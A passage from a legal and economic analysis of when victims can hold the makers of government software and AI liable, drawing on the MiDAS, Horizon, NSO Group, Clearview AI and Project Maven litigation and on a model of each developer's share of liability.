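Patti Jo Cahoo and four others sued the vendors and agency staff in federal court in March 2017. FAST Enterprises had supplied and configured the software. CSG Government Solutions had managed the project and helped write the agency's request for bids, which required a system able to decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". The surviving claim rested on Section 1983, a federal civil rights law that lets people sue anyone who uses a US state's authority to violate their constitutional rights. The plaintiffs said the vendors had helped deprive them of property without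 a fair procedure.

FAST and CSG blamed the agency, which had the final say over MiDAS, but Judge David Lawson was not persuaded. He wrote in the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that a company can be liable for someone else's decision if it was a foreseeable result of the company's work. The agency had adopted CSG's recommendation to use income spreading when better evidence was missing, but ignored its advice to tell people clearly that the questionnaire concerned fraud. Lawson found FAST's argument stronger, because FAST may have had little control over the agency's policies, but he left the question for trial.

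FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. Lawson replied that this defense protects a company that relies on existing law, but Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims. As under *Yearsley*, an instruction to act unlawfully did not protect the contractor.

The vendors could not rely on qualified immunity either. It protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law, and two agency supervisors won it on appeal in June 2023. But Lawson noted that a private company acting with a US state's authority does not have it. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court denied it to guards at a privately run prison, partly because it expected competition to discipline their employer. Damages would raise the company's costs if its guards were too aggressive, and a rival could win its contract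 if they were too timid. That reasoning is weak where the agency pays the damages and replacing the supplier takes years. The Court has been more willing to protect individuals, and in *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) it gave qualified immunity to a private lawyer whom a city had hired for an investigation. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Harris, Nolan and Gura (2026) have asked the Court to return to the subject of private parties who work with government.

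To sue under Section 1983, the plaintiffs had to show that the vendors counted as part of the government. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), Lawson wrote for the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that a company does not become a "state actor" merely by depending on public contracts. FAST and CSG qualified because their staff worked beside agency staff, used Michigan's email addresses and reported to an agency manager. This gives vendors an unfortunate incentive to deliver their software and never ask how the agency uses it. A company that stays to help is easier to sue under Section 1983, although it is also more likely to notice that something has gone wrong.

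Lawson had refused in 2020 to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, and a later ruling removed one of the five. The vendors therefore faced only four people's losses, however strong the plaintiffs' case was. The four settled in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that both vendors said they would have won at trial, and that FAST said the plaintiffs had conceded it was not responsible. The settlement came to $45,000 per plaintiff, and the $180,000 total was about a third of 1 percent of what MiDAS had cost.

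### Why the supplier is hard to reach

An agency that accuses someone is the obvious defendant. Its officials sign the letter, seize the tax refund or bring the prosecution, and the software causes harm only through the agency's decision. *Cahoo* shows that a court may still treat the software as a cause if that decision was foreseeable, but the plaintiffs spent four years in court before Lawson ruled that a jury could hear their evidence of foreseeability. The subpostmasters also had contracts with the Post Office but not with Fujitsu, so their easiest claim was against the Post Office for breach of contract.

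A victim who loses only money, without bodily injury or property damage, generally cannot recover it in tort from a stranger who was merely careless. American courts call this the economic loss rule, and English courts reach a similar result by refusing to recognize a duty of care. The families of airline passengers or injured soldiers do not face this obstacle. The usual justification for the rule is that financial harm spreads too far. If a careless driver blocks a tunnel, thousands of people may lose a day's pay, and compensating them all would be out of proportion to the driver's mistake. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

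This worry hardly applies to a supplier like Fujitsu, because Horizon's potential victims were the operators of a known set of branches and the software itself calculated how much each supposedly owed. English law has an exception for a company that takes on responsibility toward particular people who rely on its work. A subpostmaster could try to use it, but Fujitsu would answer that it had taken on responsibility only to the Post Office. Deliberate wrongs such as fraud also fall outside the rule, so it matters a great deal what Fujitsu's managers knew. A subpostmaster who went to prison suffered more than a financial loss, but would still have to connect Fujitsu to the Post Office's decision to prosecute, and witnesses are generally immune from civil suits over what they say in court.

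The economic loss rule matters greatly in public administration because software that decides benefits, taxes or debts can ruin people financially without physically injuring them. A careless developer may therefore face little tort liability for a mistake that could make it liable if it crashed a car. Section 1983 helped the MiDAS plaintiffs partly because the US Constitution protects property as well as physical safety. In the formula for the liability share, the economic loss rule lowers d, the chance that no defense defeats the claim.

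### What the agency can claim back

An agency that has compensated victims can try to recover the money from its supplier. English law allows a defendant to demand a contribution from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. But if the economic loss rule means that Fujitsu is not liable to the subpostmasters, the Post Office cannot demand a contribution for their losses and would have to rely on its contract with Fujitsu.

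Technology contracts usually cap what the supplier must pay, often at a multiple of the yearly charges. If a contract like the £40 million Horizon extension capped liability at one and a half times a year's charges, the Post Office could recover at most £60 million, or 3.5 percent of the £1.7 billion in compensation. Some claims may also be too late, because Horizon's faults went back to 1999 and a claim for breach of an ordinary contract in England normally expires after six years, though deliberate concealment can extend that.

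The agency's defense against victims' claims can prevent it from using even these rights. While the Post Office was telling courts that Horizon was reliable, it could hardly sue Fujitsu for supplying an unreliable system. Michigan's agency likewise told federal officials in 2015 that it knew of no rule against automated fraud decisions. An agency that fights its victims for years also defends its supplier at public expense. The Post Office spent £308 million on law firms over 11 years, according to a freedom of information response reported by Computer Weekly.

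In the earlier example, a developer can spend $10 million to prevent $20 million of expected harm. If victims can sue only the agency, the developer's share of liability is the fraction of the harm that the agency pays for, multiplied by the fraction of those payments that the agency recovers from the developer. If the agency pays for 60 percent of the harm and recovers 3.5 percent of that, the share is 0.021, and the precaution reduces the developer's expected liability by only $420,000. Under Byrne's equal split, the share would be 0.3 and the reduction $6 million, still less than the precaution costs. Even if the agency compensated every victim in full, it would have to recover more than half of its payments before the developer would buy the precaution.

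These figures assume that the split is settled beforehand. Fujitsu's contribution is a voluntary promise, so its size depends mostly on what Fujitsu would lose by refusing. Suppose it earns a 10 percent profit on £450 million of government contracts a year. A ten-year ban from all that work would cost it £450 million in profit, a little over half of the £850 million that an equal split would require. Ministers would need a stronger threat to get the full amount, and they cannot easily impose even a ban while branches still run on Horizon. Fujitsu's reputation with private customers, or a court judgment for Castleton, might add to the pressure.

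In 2022 the Michigan agency announced that it would replace MiDAS with a $78 million system from a different company, Deloitte. This was a loss for FAST, but it came seven years after the agency had switched off automatic fraud decisions. The director said MiDAS no longer met users' needs, so other vendors had little reason to see the change as punishment for the false accusations.

An agency has more bargaining power before it signs. It could raise or remove the cap on the supplier's liability for harm to members of the public, or require the supplier to disclose known faults to anyone accused on the basis of the system's data. Bidders would charge more for accepting this risk, and small firms might not bid. English law also lets a contract give outsiders the right to enforce its terms, although commercial contracts routinely exclude that right. If Fujitsu's contract had promised accurate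 accounts and let subpostmasters enforce the promise, a subpostmaster whose branch showed a false shortfall could have sued Fujitsu without proving that it owed a duty in tort. The Post Office would also have found it harder to keep fault reports between itself and Fujitsu.

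## NSO Group and Clearview AI, software firms sued by people who were not their customers

Most victims of Horizon and MiDAS brought claims against the agency that had accused them. People whose phones were targeted with NSO Group's spyware could rarely do that, because the agencies using it belonged to foreign governments. People whose photographs Clearview AI had collected objected to the database itself, regardless of who searched it. In both cases the plaintiffs sued the supplier, which had never sold them anything and had little money.

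### Spyware sold only to governments

NSO Group is an Israeli company that makes Pegasus, software that secretly gives its operator access to the contents of a phone. NSO needs a license from Israel's defense ministry to export Pegasus, and it says it sells only to police and intelligence agencies, for use against terrorists and serious criminals. But researchers have found journalists, lawyers and dissidents among the targets.

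In 2019 NSO's spyware targeted about 1,400 WhatsApp users. WhatsApp and its owner, now called Meta, sued NSO in California that October. They argued that NSO had broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a similar California law and WhatsApp's terms of service, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The federal act exempts lawfully authorized investigations by American police and intelligence agencies but not by foreign ones, so NSO needed another defense.

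### Borrowing a foreign government's immunity

Foreign governments are generally immune from suit in American courts. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 extends this immunity to their "agencies or instrumentalities", which include companies they own. NSO did not qualify because private investors owned it. It instead claimed an older, judge-made immunity that protects foreign officials for their official acts, arguing that it too had acted as an agent of governments. The Supreme Court had held in *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010) that the 1976 act leaves this immunity in place for individuals.

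One precedent, *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), helped NSO. An American security company guarding a Saudi princess in California had denied a female guard a promotion because Saudi officers objected to a woman in the job. The Fourth Circuit held that the company shared Saudi Arabia's immunity because it had followed the Saudi government's orders. This resembles the Yearsley defense, except that a foreign government gave the instructions.

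The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, rejected NSO's claim of immunity in November 2021. It held that the 1976 act is the only source of foreign sovereign immunity for companies, so a private firm that falls outside the act's definition has none, whatever its customers do with the product. NSO asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. The Biden administration advised against it, noting that no foreign government had supported NSO's claim and that NSO had not named the governments it said it had served. The Court declined to hear the case in January 2023.

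NSO still gained time from its appeals, which took two and a half years. Courts treat foreign sovereign immunity as a right not to stand trial, so NSO could appeal as soon as the trial judge ruled against it in July 2020. GEO could not do this under *Yearsley*. If NSO had won, d (the chance that no defense defeats a claim) would have fallen to zero for many companies that spy on behalf of foreign governments.

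### From $168 million to $4.4 million

NSO then argued that much of the evidence WhatsApp wanted, including the Pegasus code, consisted of state secrets that it could not legally produce in the United States. Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp, says it won that dispute. According to leaked documents that the Guardian reported on in 2024, Israeli officials had removed files from NSO's offices in July 2020 to keep them out of the case.

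Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO was liable and left the damages to a jury. In May 2025 the jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation, mostly for the time its staff spent responding to the attack, and about $167.3 million in punitive damages. The compensation comes to $318 per targeted user, but the users were not plaintiffs and received none of it.

The punitive award was 376 times the compensation. The Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. SecurityWeek reports that NSO wanted the total cut to $1.77 million. In October 2025 Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. The final judgment was $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025).

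Because punitive damages were limited to a multiple of compensation, the choice of plaintiff affected how severely the court could punish NSO. WhatsApp had the money to bring the case, but its own losses were a small part of the harm. If the 1,400 users had sued together and proved losses of $50,000 each, their compensation would have been $70 million, and the same multiple would have allowed punitive damages of $630 million.

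NSO could not have paid the jury's award anyway, because the award was 33 times the group's bank balance. Its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified that the group had about $5.1 million in the bank and had lost $12 million in 2024.

### The order to stay off WhatsApp

Hamilton also granted a permanent injunction that forbids NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users. She reasoned that WhatsApp sells privacy, so breaking into it damages the business itself, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. NSO said more about this order than about the $4.4 million, telling the court that an injunction could "force NSO out of business", as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp* reports.

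NSO is appealing Hamilton's rulings on liability, damages and the injunction. In December 2025 she refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, partly because she found that NSO had not shown it was likely to win. In May 2026 eleven civil society groups, including the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), filed a brief defending the injunction, according to CPJ (2026). MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) reports that NSO filed a reply in August. The appeal is still pending.

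Enforcing the injunction has been hard. In June 2026 Meta said it had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick WhatsApp users, and asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*). A Meta investigator had attributed 23 new accounts to NSO, but Meta would not explain in detail how, because spyware makers could use the explanation to avoid detection. Hamilton denied the request in October, ruling that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding the details and had not provided clear and convincing evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar concern about disclosure.

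An injunction is a much weaker deterrent when the plaintiff cannot detect and prove breaches. If WhatsApp could prove only one breach in ten, the penalty for each proven breach would have to exceed ten times what NSO earned per breach to deter the company.

### Export restrictions did more damage, sooner

The lawsuit was only one of NSO's problems, and most of its decline came before any court had found it liable. Investors bought the company in 2019 at a valuation of about $1 billion. On November 3, 2021, the US Commerce Department added NSO to its Entity List, so anyone exporting American technology to NSO needs a license, which the department refuses by default. The credit-rating agency Moody's downgraded NSO that month and warned that the company might default on about $500 million of debt. By the following spring, the consultants managing the fund that owned NSO considered its shares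 worthless. L3Harris, an American defense contractor, then dropped a plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected.

The Ninth Circuit rejected NSO's claim of immunity five days after the Commerce Department listed the company, so the effects of the two decisions on NSO's value overlap. Publicity from the suit may also have encouraged the government to act. But fear of damages is unlikely to explain much of the fall in value. The department could act without proving its case to a jury, and the listing discouraged NSO's suppliers, lenders and potential buyers simultaneously. However, officials can remove a company from the list when their policy changes, while NSO needs a court to lift the injunction.

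In October 2025 a group of American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds bought control of NSO, reportedly for tens of millions of dollars. The new owners made David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, executive chairman. NSO was still on the US blacklist in June 2026.

### A search engine for faces

Clearview collects photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to convert each face into a set of measurements, called a faceprint. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Clearview claimed to hold more than 10 billion faceprints by 2022, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's statement *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*.

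The main legal threat came from Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a private company to notify people and get their written consent before it collects their fingerprints or faceprints. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that they don't have to prove any injury beyond the violation itself. If they had to, q, the chance that a victim can sue and prove the case, would be very low for a privacy claim.

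The act's definition of a "private entity", as published by the Illinois General Assembly, excludes state and local agencies. A separate exemption covers contractors of those agencies "when working for" them, but it does not mention federal agencies.

An Illinois appeals court clarified those words in April 2026, in *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services*, published by NoticeRegistry. Cornerstone, which supports people with disabilities, had recorded its employees' hours with a fingerprint clock. It got between 60 and 73 percent of its revenue from a state agency, and argued that this work exempted it from the act entirely. The court held that getting most of its revenue from the state did not protect Cornerstone by itself. A contractor does not have to work only for the government to qualify, but the exemption covers only violations within the scope of its government work.

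This rule is hard to apply to Clearview because one database serves every customer. When an Illinois police department orders a search, Clearview is plainly working for the department. But the exemption is better read as covering only the search and not the earlier collection of faces, since no agency asked Clearview to collect the whole population's faces. Clearview could argue that it also collects faces so that police can search them, but it began collecting them before most departments had signed up, and it let private companies search the same faces. No court has settled the point.

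### How the lawsuits pushed Clearview toward the police

Clearview used to have many private users. Walmart, Bank of America and Macy's had tried its software, and Bank of America employees had run more than 1,900 searches, according to BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Says It Will No Longer Provide Facial Recognition*. In May 2020, facing a request for an injunction under the Illinois act, Clearview told a federal court that it was canceling every account in Illinois and every account not associated with a government body, and argued that this made the injunction unnecessary.

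The ACLU and several other groups sued the same month and settled two years later. With narrow exceptions, the settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to the database. Clearview also can't sell access to state and local agencies in Illinois for five years, so it has given up the contractor exemption there until 2027. It had to let Illinois residents block their faces from search results, and it had to stop offering free trials to police officers without their employers' knowledge.

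Both the ACLU and Clearview called their settlement a big win. One of the company's lawyers said it would make "no changes to its current business model", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU, declares 'a huge win'*. The direct cost was $250,000 in legal fees and $50,000 for advertisements about the opt-out. A shop can no longer use Clearview to identify everyone who walks in, which is a large gain in privacy. But Clearview had already left the private market, and it could go on collecting faces for police in most of the country.

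When liability falls mainly on private sales, leaving the private market can be cheaper for a developer than taking more care. For example, a developer might earn $25 million a year from private customers and $20 million from police, before paying for any harm. Its private sales cause $40 million of harm a year, and its police sales cause $20 million. A $10 million precaution would halve both harms. The developer pays for all the private harm but, because of an exemption, only a tenth of the police harm.

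| What the developer does | Yearly profit with the exemption | Yearly profit without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to both, no precaution | $3 million | −$15 million |
| Sells to both, takes the precaution | $14 million | $5 million |
| Sells only to police, no precaution | $18 million | $0 |
| Sells only to police, takes the precaution | $9 million | $0 |

The developer does best by dropping its private customers and skipping the precaution if government work is exempt, and by keeping both kinds of customer and taking the precaution if it is not. The figures are invented, and Clearview had other reasons to prefer police work, including public anger over its private sales. But the example shows why an exemption for government work can matter even to people whom the private sales would have harmed, because the exemption leads the developer to change its customers instead of improving its product.

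### Compensation in shares

Other people had been suing Clearview since early 2020, after the New York Times exposed its database. A federal panel sent eleven of the cases to a judge in Chicago, who handled them together as a class action on behalf of nearly everyone whose face was online. Clearview could not afford a cash settlement because it depended on investors and on government contracts, which "had dried up during the litigation," according to a court memo quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*.

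The two sides agreed instead that the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview if the company was sold or went public. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or, until a deadline in September 2027, demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. In *Injury Equity*, Schaack (2025) calls this a "future stakes settlement" and describes it as a new way to recover money from companies that are practically judgment-proof.

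The class's lawyers put Clearview's value at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. The settlement entitled each Illinois resident to ten equal portions of this money, each resident of California, New York or Virginia to five, and everybody else to one. If every American had claimed, an Illinois resident would have received about 71 cents and a Texan about 7 cents, before lawyers' fees. Actual claimants would have received more, because most people never file a claim.

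Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned her approval on July 13, 2026, in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026).

### Why the court rejected the settlement

Two class members, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, had appealed. Their lawyers at Public Citizen argued that the settlement made class members endorse the activity they said was unlawful. Under the revenue option, for example, every new police contract would increase the class's payment. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six Clearview accounts in September 2026 for missing-person investigations. Under that option, 17 percent of the revenue from those accounts would have counted toward compensating people for being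 in the database.

The Seventh Circuit was not persuaded. It said that the objection's weight depended on the strength of privacy claims that nobody had yet tested in court, and that the objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. It also said that it was for legislatures to decide whether society should allow such a database, and noted that the database had helped to solve crimes and clear innocent people.

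The objectors also complained that the settlement would not stop Clearview from collecting faces. The attorneys general of 24 US states and the District of Columbia supported them, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. The court answered that only the Illinois residents had claims under the biometric act, and that the ACLU settlement had already given them much of what an injunction could. Clearview was unlikely to agree to abandon its business, so the class would have had to win at trial, and the mediator thought a trial might use up all the company's money.

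The court responded to the complaint that the class might never be paid by saying that the realistic alternative was bankruptcy, in which the class would rank behind other creditors. But it criticized Coleman for approving the settlement without examining Clearview's revenue, since the revenue option was probably the class's best chance of getting anything.

The objectors won on a different point, that nobody had represented the class members who would get only one share. Everyone who approved the settlement for the class lived in a US state whose residents would get at least five. All eight original representatives had refused to sign the settlement, and the lawyers had replaced them. The court sent the case back, and the parties may agree on a similar settlement if they fix these problems.

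A new settlement on the same terms would compensate victims but do little to change Clearview's behavior. An owner who has given up 23 percent of a company keeps 77 percent of the gain from any decision and bears 77 percent of the cost, so the most profitable option stays the most profitable. Sharing revenue might make Clearview sell a little less, but it wouldn't reward the company for collecting fewer faces or making fewer false matches.

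The prospect of losing part of their company might still deter future founders. At Clearview's 2024 valuation, though, the other shareholders would have kept shares worth about $173 million, a good return even after settling the claims over its database.

Schaack suggests letting class members trade their shares in the settlement, so that anyone with moral objections to profiting from Clearview could take cash at once. The Seventh Circuit found the idea intriguing. However, whoever bought the shares would want Clearview to sell as much as possible.

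### When an injunction works better than damages

Neither company could pay more than a fraction of the damages it might owe. If Clearview had owed $1,000 to each of 10 million Illinois residents, its total liability would have been $10 billion, 44 times its 2024 valuation.

An injunction doesn't solve this judgment-proof problem, because the owners still can't lose more than the company is worth. But the plaintiff doesn't have to put a price on the harm, and the order protects people even if the defendant has no money. It also threatens future profits, which matters for a software firm because most of its value lies in expected sales rather than cash or buildings.

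In 2022 Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Clearview about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. A tribunal overturned both decisions the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work it considered outside British data law. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025. In October 2026 Clearview was still fighting the case and warned that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

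But an injunction comes after the harm, and protects only what the plaintiff asked the court to protect. Hamilton's order doesn't protect people whom Pegasus reaches by another route. An injunction is also harder to get against a company that works for the American government, because a judge has to weigh the public interest and the company can say that soldiers or police need its product. In patent law, Congress has ruled out injunctions against federal contractors who use a patent with the government's consent, so the inventor can only claim money from the government.

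### Who can afford to sue

WhatsApp litigated for six years to win a judgment that is a trivial sum for its owner, Meta. Because WhatsApp didn't need NSO's money, it could pursue the case for that long and ask for an order that might put NSO out of business.

The lawyers for the Clearview class would be paid only if the class was. Bankrupting Clearview would have left them with nothing, so they had a strong reason to keep it in business. The ACLU, a nonprofit funded largely by donations, had no such reason, and it used its claim to change Clearview's conduct. Individuals targeted with NSO's Pegasus spyware have struggled to keep their suits in American courts. EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* contrasts WhatsApp's victory over NSO with a Salvadoran journalist's suit, which a California judge dismissed because he thought it belonged in another country's courts. An appeals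 court revived that suit in July 2025. The widow of Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist murdered in 2018, also sued NSO, but courts in Virginia held that they had no jurisdiction over the company.

The privacy class also did not sue over police acting on false matches. In 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Quran Reid for nearly a week on a Louisiana warrant that detectives had obtained after a Clearview search. He had never been to Louisiana. He sued the sheriff and a detective, and as with MiDAS, the supplier was not the obvious defendant.

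### An AI developer with no private customers to lose

The lawsuits pushed Clearview to sell only to the state. A company that already does so has no private customers to lose, and a legal exemption may cover much of its work. If it is also small, it may be judgment-proof.

An AI developer that sells mainly to the state still needs private suppliers. It may rent computing power from a cloud company, build on another laboratory's model or train on someone else's data. These suppliers can refuse to serve it, and the larger ones can pay for a case like WhatsApp's if it breaks their terms. But they would sue over their own losses. A cloud company might object to a developer that attacks its network but not to one whose drone software misidentifies a farmer.

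A legislature could give the farmer, or the man wrongly arrested, some of the advantages the other plaintiffs had. Fixed damages like those in the Illinois act make small losses worth suing over, and letting nonprofits seek injunctions would help people who can't afford to sue. Neither reform would do much while an exemption covers everything a contractor does for the government. Illinois could keep the exemption for searches that an agency orders but state that it doesn't cover collecting the faces, so a company couldn't avoid the consent rules by promising to sell only to police.

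## Project Maven and the Pentagon's language-model contracts

In October 2019, American helicopters fired on a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha, where US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The three men inside were on their way home from work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that American personnel had missed the vehicle until AI from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected it. The ground commander then called in the attack. The military later rejected Barakat's claim of harm.

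### From drone footage to a permanent program

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone footage automatically. Google was an early partner, but more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work. Google did not seek another contract, and Palantir took its place.

Palantir's Maven Smart System puts data from drones, satellites, radar and intelligence reports on one screen. Image-recognition models, which several contractors helped train, mark possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. Palantir says the software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report in The Business Standard, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

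On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, with its own line in the defense budget. An analyst quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) called this as permanent a position as a Pentagon program can have. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. By September more than 100,000 personnel were using the system (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

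Reuters described Maven in March as the US military's primary AI operating system. By then, American forces had carried out thousands of strikes on Iran in three weeks. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the targets Maven helped to find.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. For the two years before that, Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes there and at least 25 civilian deaths. For the two years after, it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

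These figures do not show that Maven caused the extra deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths. Deaths per strike also rose, from 0.39 to 0.52, but shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where commanders no longer needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians.

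Maven may have added to the number of strikes by finding targets faster, but the data are not enough to separate that effect from the change in policy. The data also don't support the claim that AI has made targeting safer for civilians. A plaintiff would face an even harder problem, because a court would need evidence about one particular strike.

### A civilian hurt in a strike abroad

Barakat could not sue the US government for his injuries, because the FTCA excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat. He could try to sue a developer under the tort law of the developer's home state, but he would first have to find out which contractor's model had detected the vehicle. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, when the journalist Katrina Manson published a book about the program. Most US states give injured people two or three years to sue, so he would also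 need a court to start that period on the day he could have learned of the software's role.

The developer would probably invoke the political-question doctrine, under which courts refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or for which judges have no workable legal standard. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed, because it would not review the president's choice of target. The doctrine also protected a supplier in *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), where the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit against the maker of bulldozers that the Israeli army had used to demolish Palestinian homes. The court did not want to judge the US government's decision to pay for the bulldozers.

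Barakat could answer that he is challenging how a company tested its software, which courts judge routinely, and not the commander's decision to attack. But he would have to prove that better software would have prevented his injury. The jury would then have to decide what the commander would have done with more accurate information, and the developer would argue that this requires the jury to judge a military decision.

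Families brought a similar case long before Maven. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was using Aegis, a computerized system for tracking and attacking aircraft. Relatives of the dead sued the government and several companies that had worked on Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the case did not raise a political question, but dismissed it under the FTCA's exception for combat, which it extended to the contractors. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million.

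*Hencely*, the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on the Bagram bombing, weakens the part of *Koohi* that protected the contractors, because it limits their protection to conduct the government ordered or authorized. But the makers of a system like Aegis might still win under *Boyle* by showing that the Navy had approved the feature at fault. No lawsuit over a Maven strike appears to have become public.

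### A soldier hurt by a system error

Suppose Maven labels an American truck as an enemy rocket launcher, an artillery crew fires on it, and the driver loses a leg. The Feres rule bars a suit against the Army, so the driver sues the developer for failing to test the model on trucks covered in dust. *Boyle* might not protect the developer if the Army only set an overall accuracy target and never considered dusty trucks.

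The state-secrets privilege may be a bigger obstacle. It lets the government withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether it applies. If it does, the case can continue without the evidence. But the judge must dismiss the case if the plaintiff can't prove their claim without the evidence, if the defendant needs it for a valid defense, or if any trial would risk disclosure.

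Courts have already dismissed a similar suit over an automated weapon. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles struck the American frigate *Stark*, killing 37 of the crew. Survivors and families sued General Dynamics and other companies over the Phalanx, an automated gun meant to shoot down incoming missiles. They offered to rely on unclassified evidence, but the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992). The court reasoned that a jury could not decide whether the gun was defective without learning secret information about what the Navy had designed it to do.

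The state secrets privilege belongs to the government, which can join a suit between private parties to claim it. Officials can therefore protect a supplier whose failure would also embarrass them. The Air Force withheld an accident report in *Reynolds*, the 1953 case that established the modern privilege. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the plane's secret equipment. Congress could reduce this problem by letting lawyers with security clearances examine classified evidence in civil suits, as they can in criminal trials under a 1980 law.

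The political-question doctrine can also block soldiers' suits. Two federal appeals courts reached opposite results after electric shocks injured a Marine and killed a soldier at bases in Iraq where KBR did electrical work. In *Taylor v. KBR* (2011), the Fourth Circuit dismissed the Marine's suit because KBR blamed the Marines' own wiring, and judging that defense would have meant judging military decisions. In *Harris v. KBR* (2013), the Third Circuit let the soldier's parents proceed because it thought the trial court could avoid most of the military questions, depending on which US state's law applied. A developer can therefore improve its chances of dismissal by arguing that the military's own decisions caused the injury.

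### A US resident detained on a false match

A third victim is a man in the United States whom police hold for two days after software wrongly matches him to a photograph of a suspect. If the officers work for a city, he can sue them under Section 1983, the civil rights law that the MiDAS plaintiffs used, and can sue the city if its policies caused the arrest. If they are federal agents, the FTCA allows claims for false arrest, but the Supreme Court held in *Martin v. United States* (2025), a case about an FBI raid on the wrong house, that the discretionary-function exception can still block such claims.

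He will find it harder to hold the developer liable, even though state secrets and political questions seldom arise in ordinary policing and *Boyle* gives little protection to the seller of a product that many departments buy off the shelf. The developer will argue that it sold the match as a lead and that the police should have checked it. Many courts are also reluctant to award damages for carelessness that caused no physical injury. And he may never learn that he was identified by software, because police reports often don't mention it.

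Most people wrongly arrested after a false facial-recognition match have sued only the police. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over stolen watches after a false match and held him for about 30 hours. He sued the city but not the company that supplied the software. The city settled in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people solely on the basis of a match.

The table gives illustrative guesses for each plaintiff. The value of r in particular depends on contract terms, which vary from sale to sale. The last column uses the earlier example, in which a $10 million precaution prevents $20 million of expected harm.

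| Victim | Can the victim sue the government? | Main obstacles to suing the developer | q | d | r | s | Saving the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
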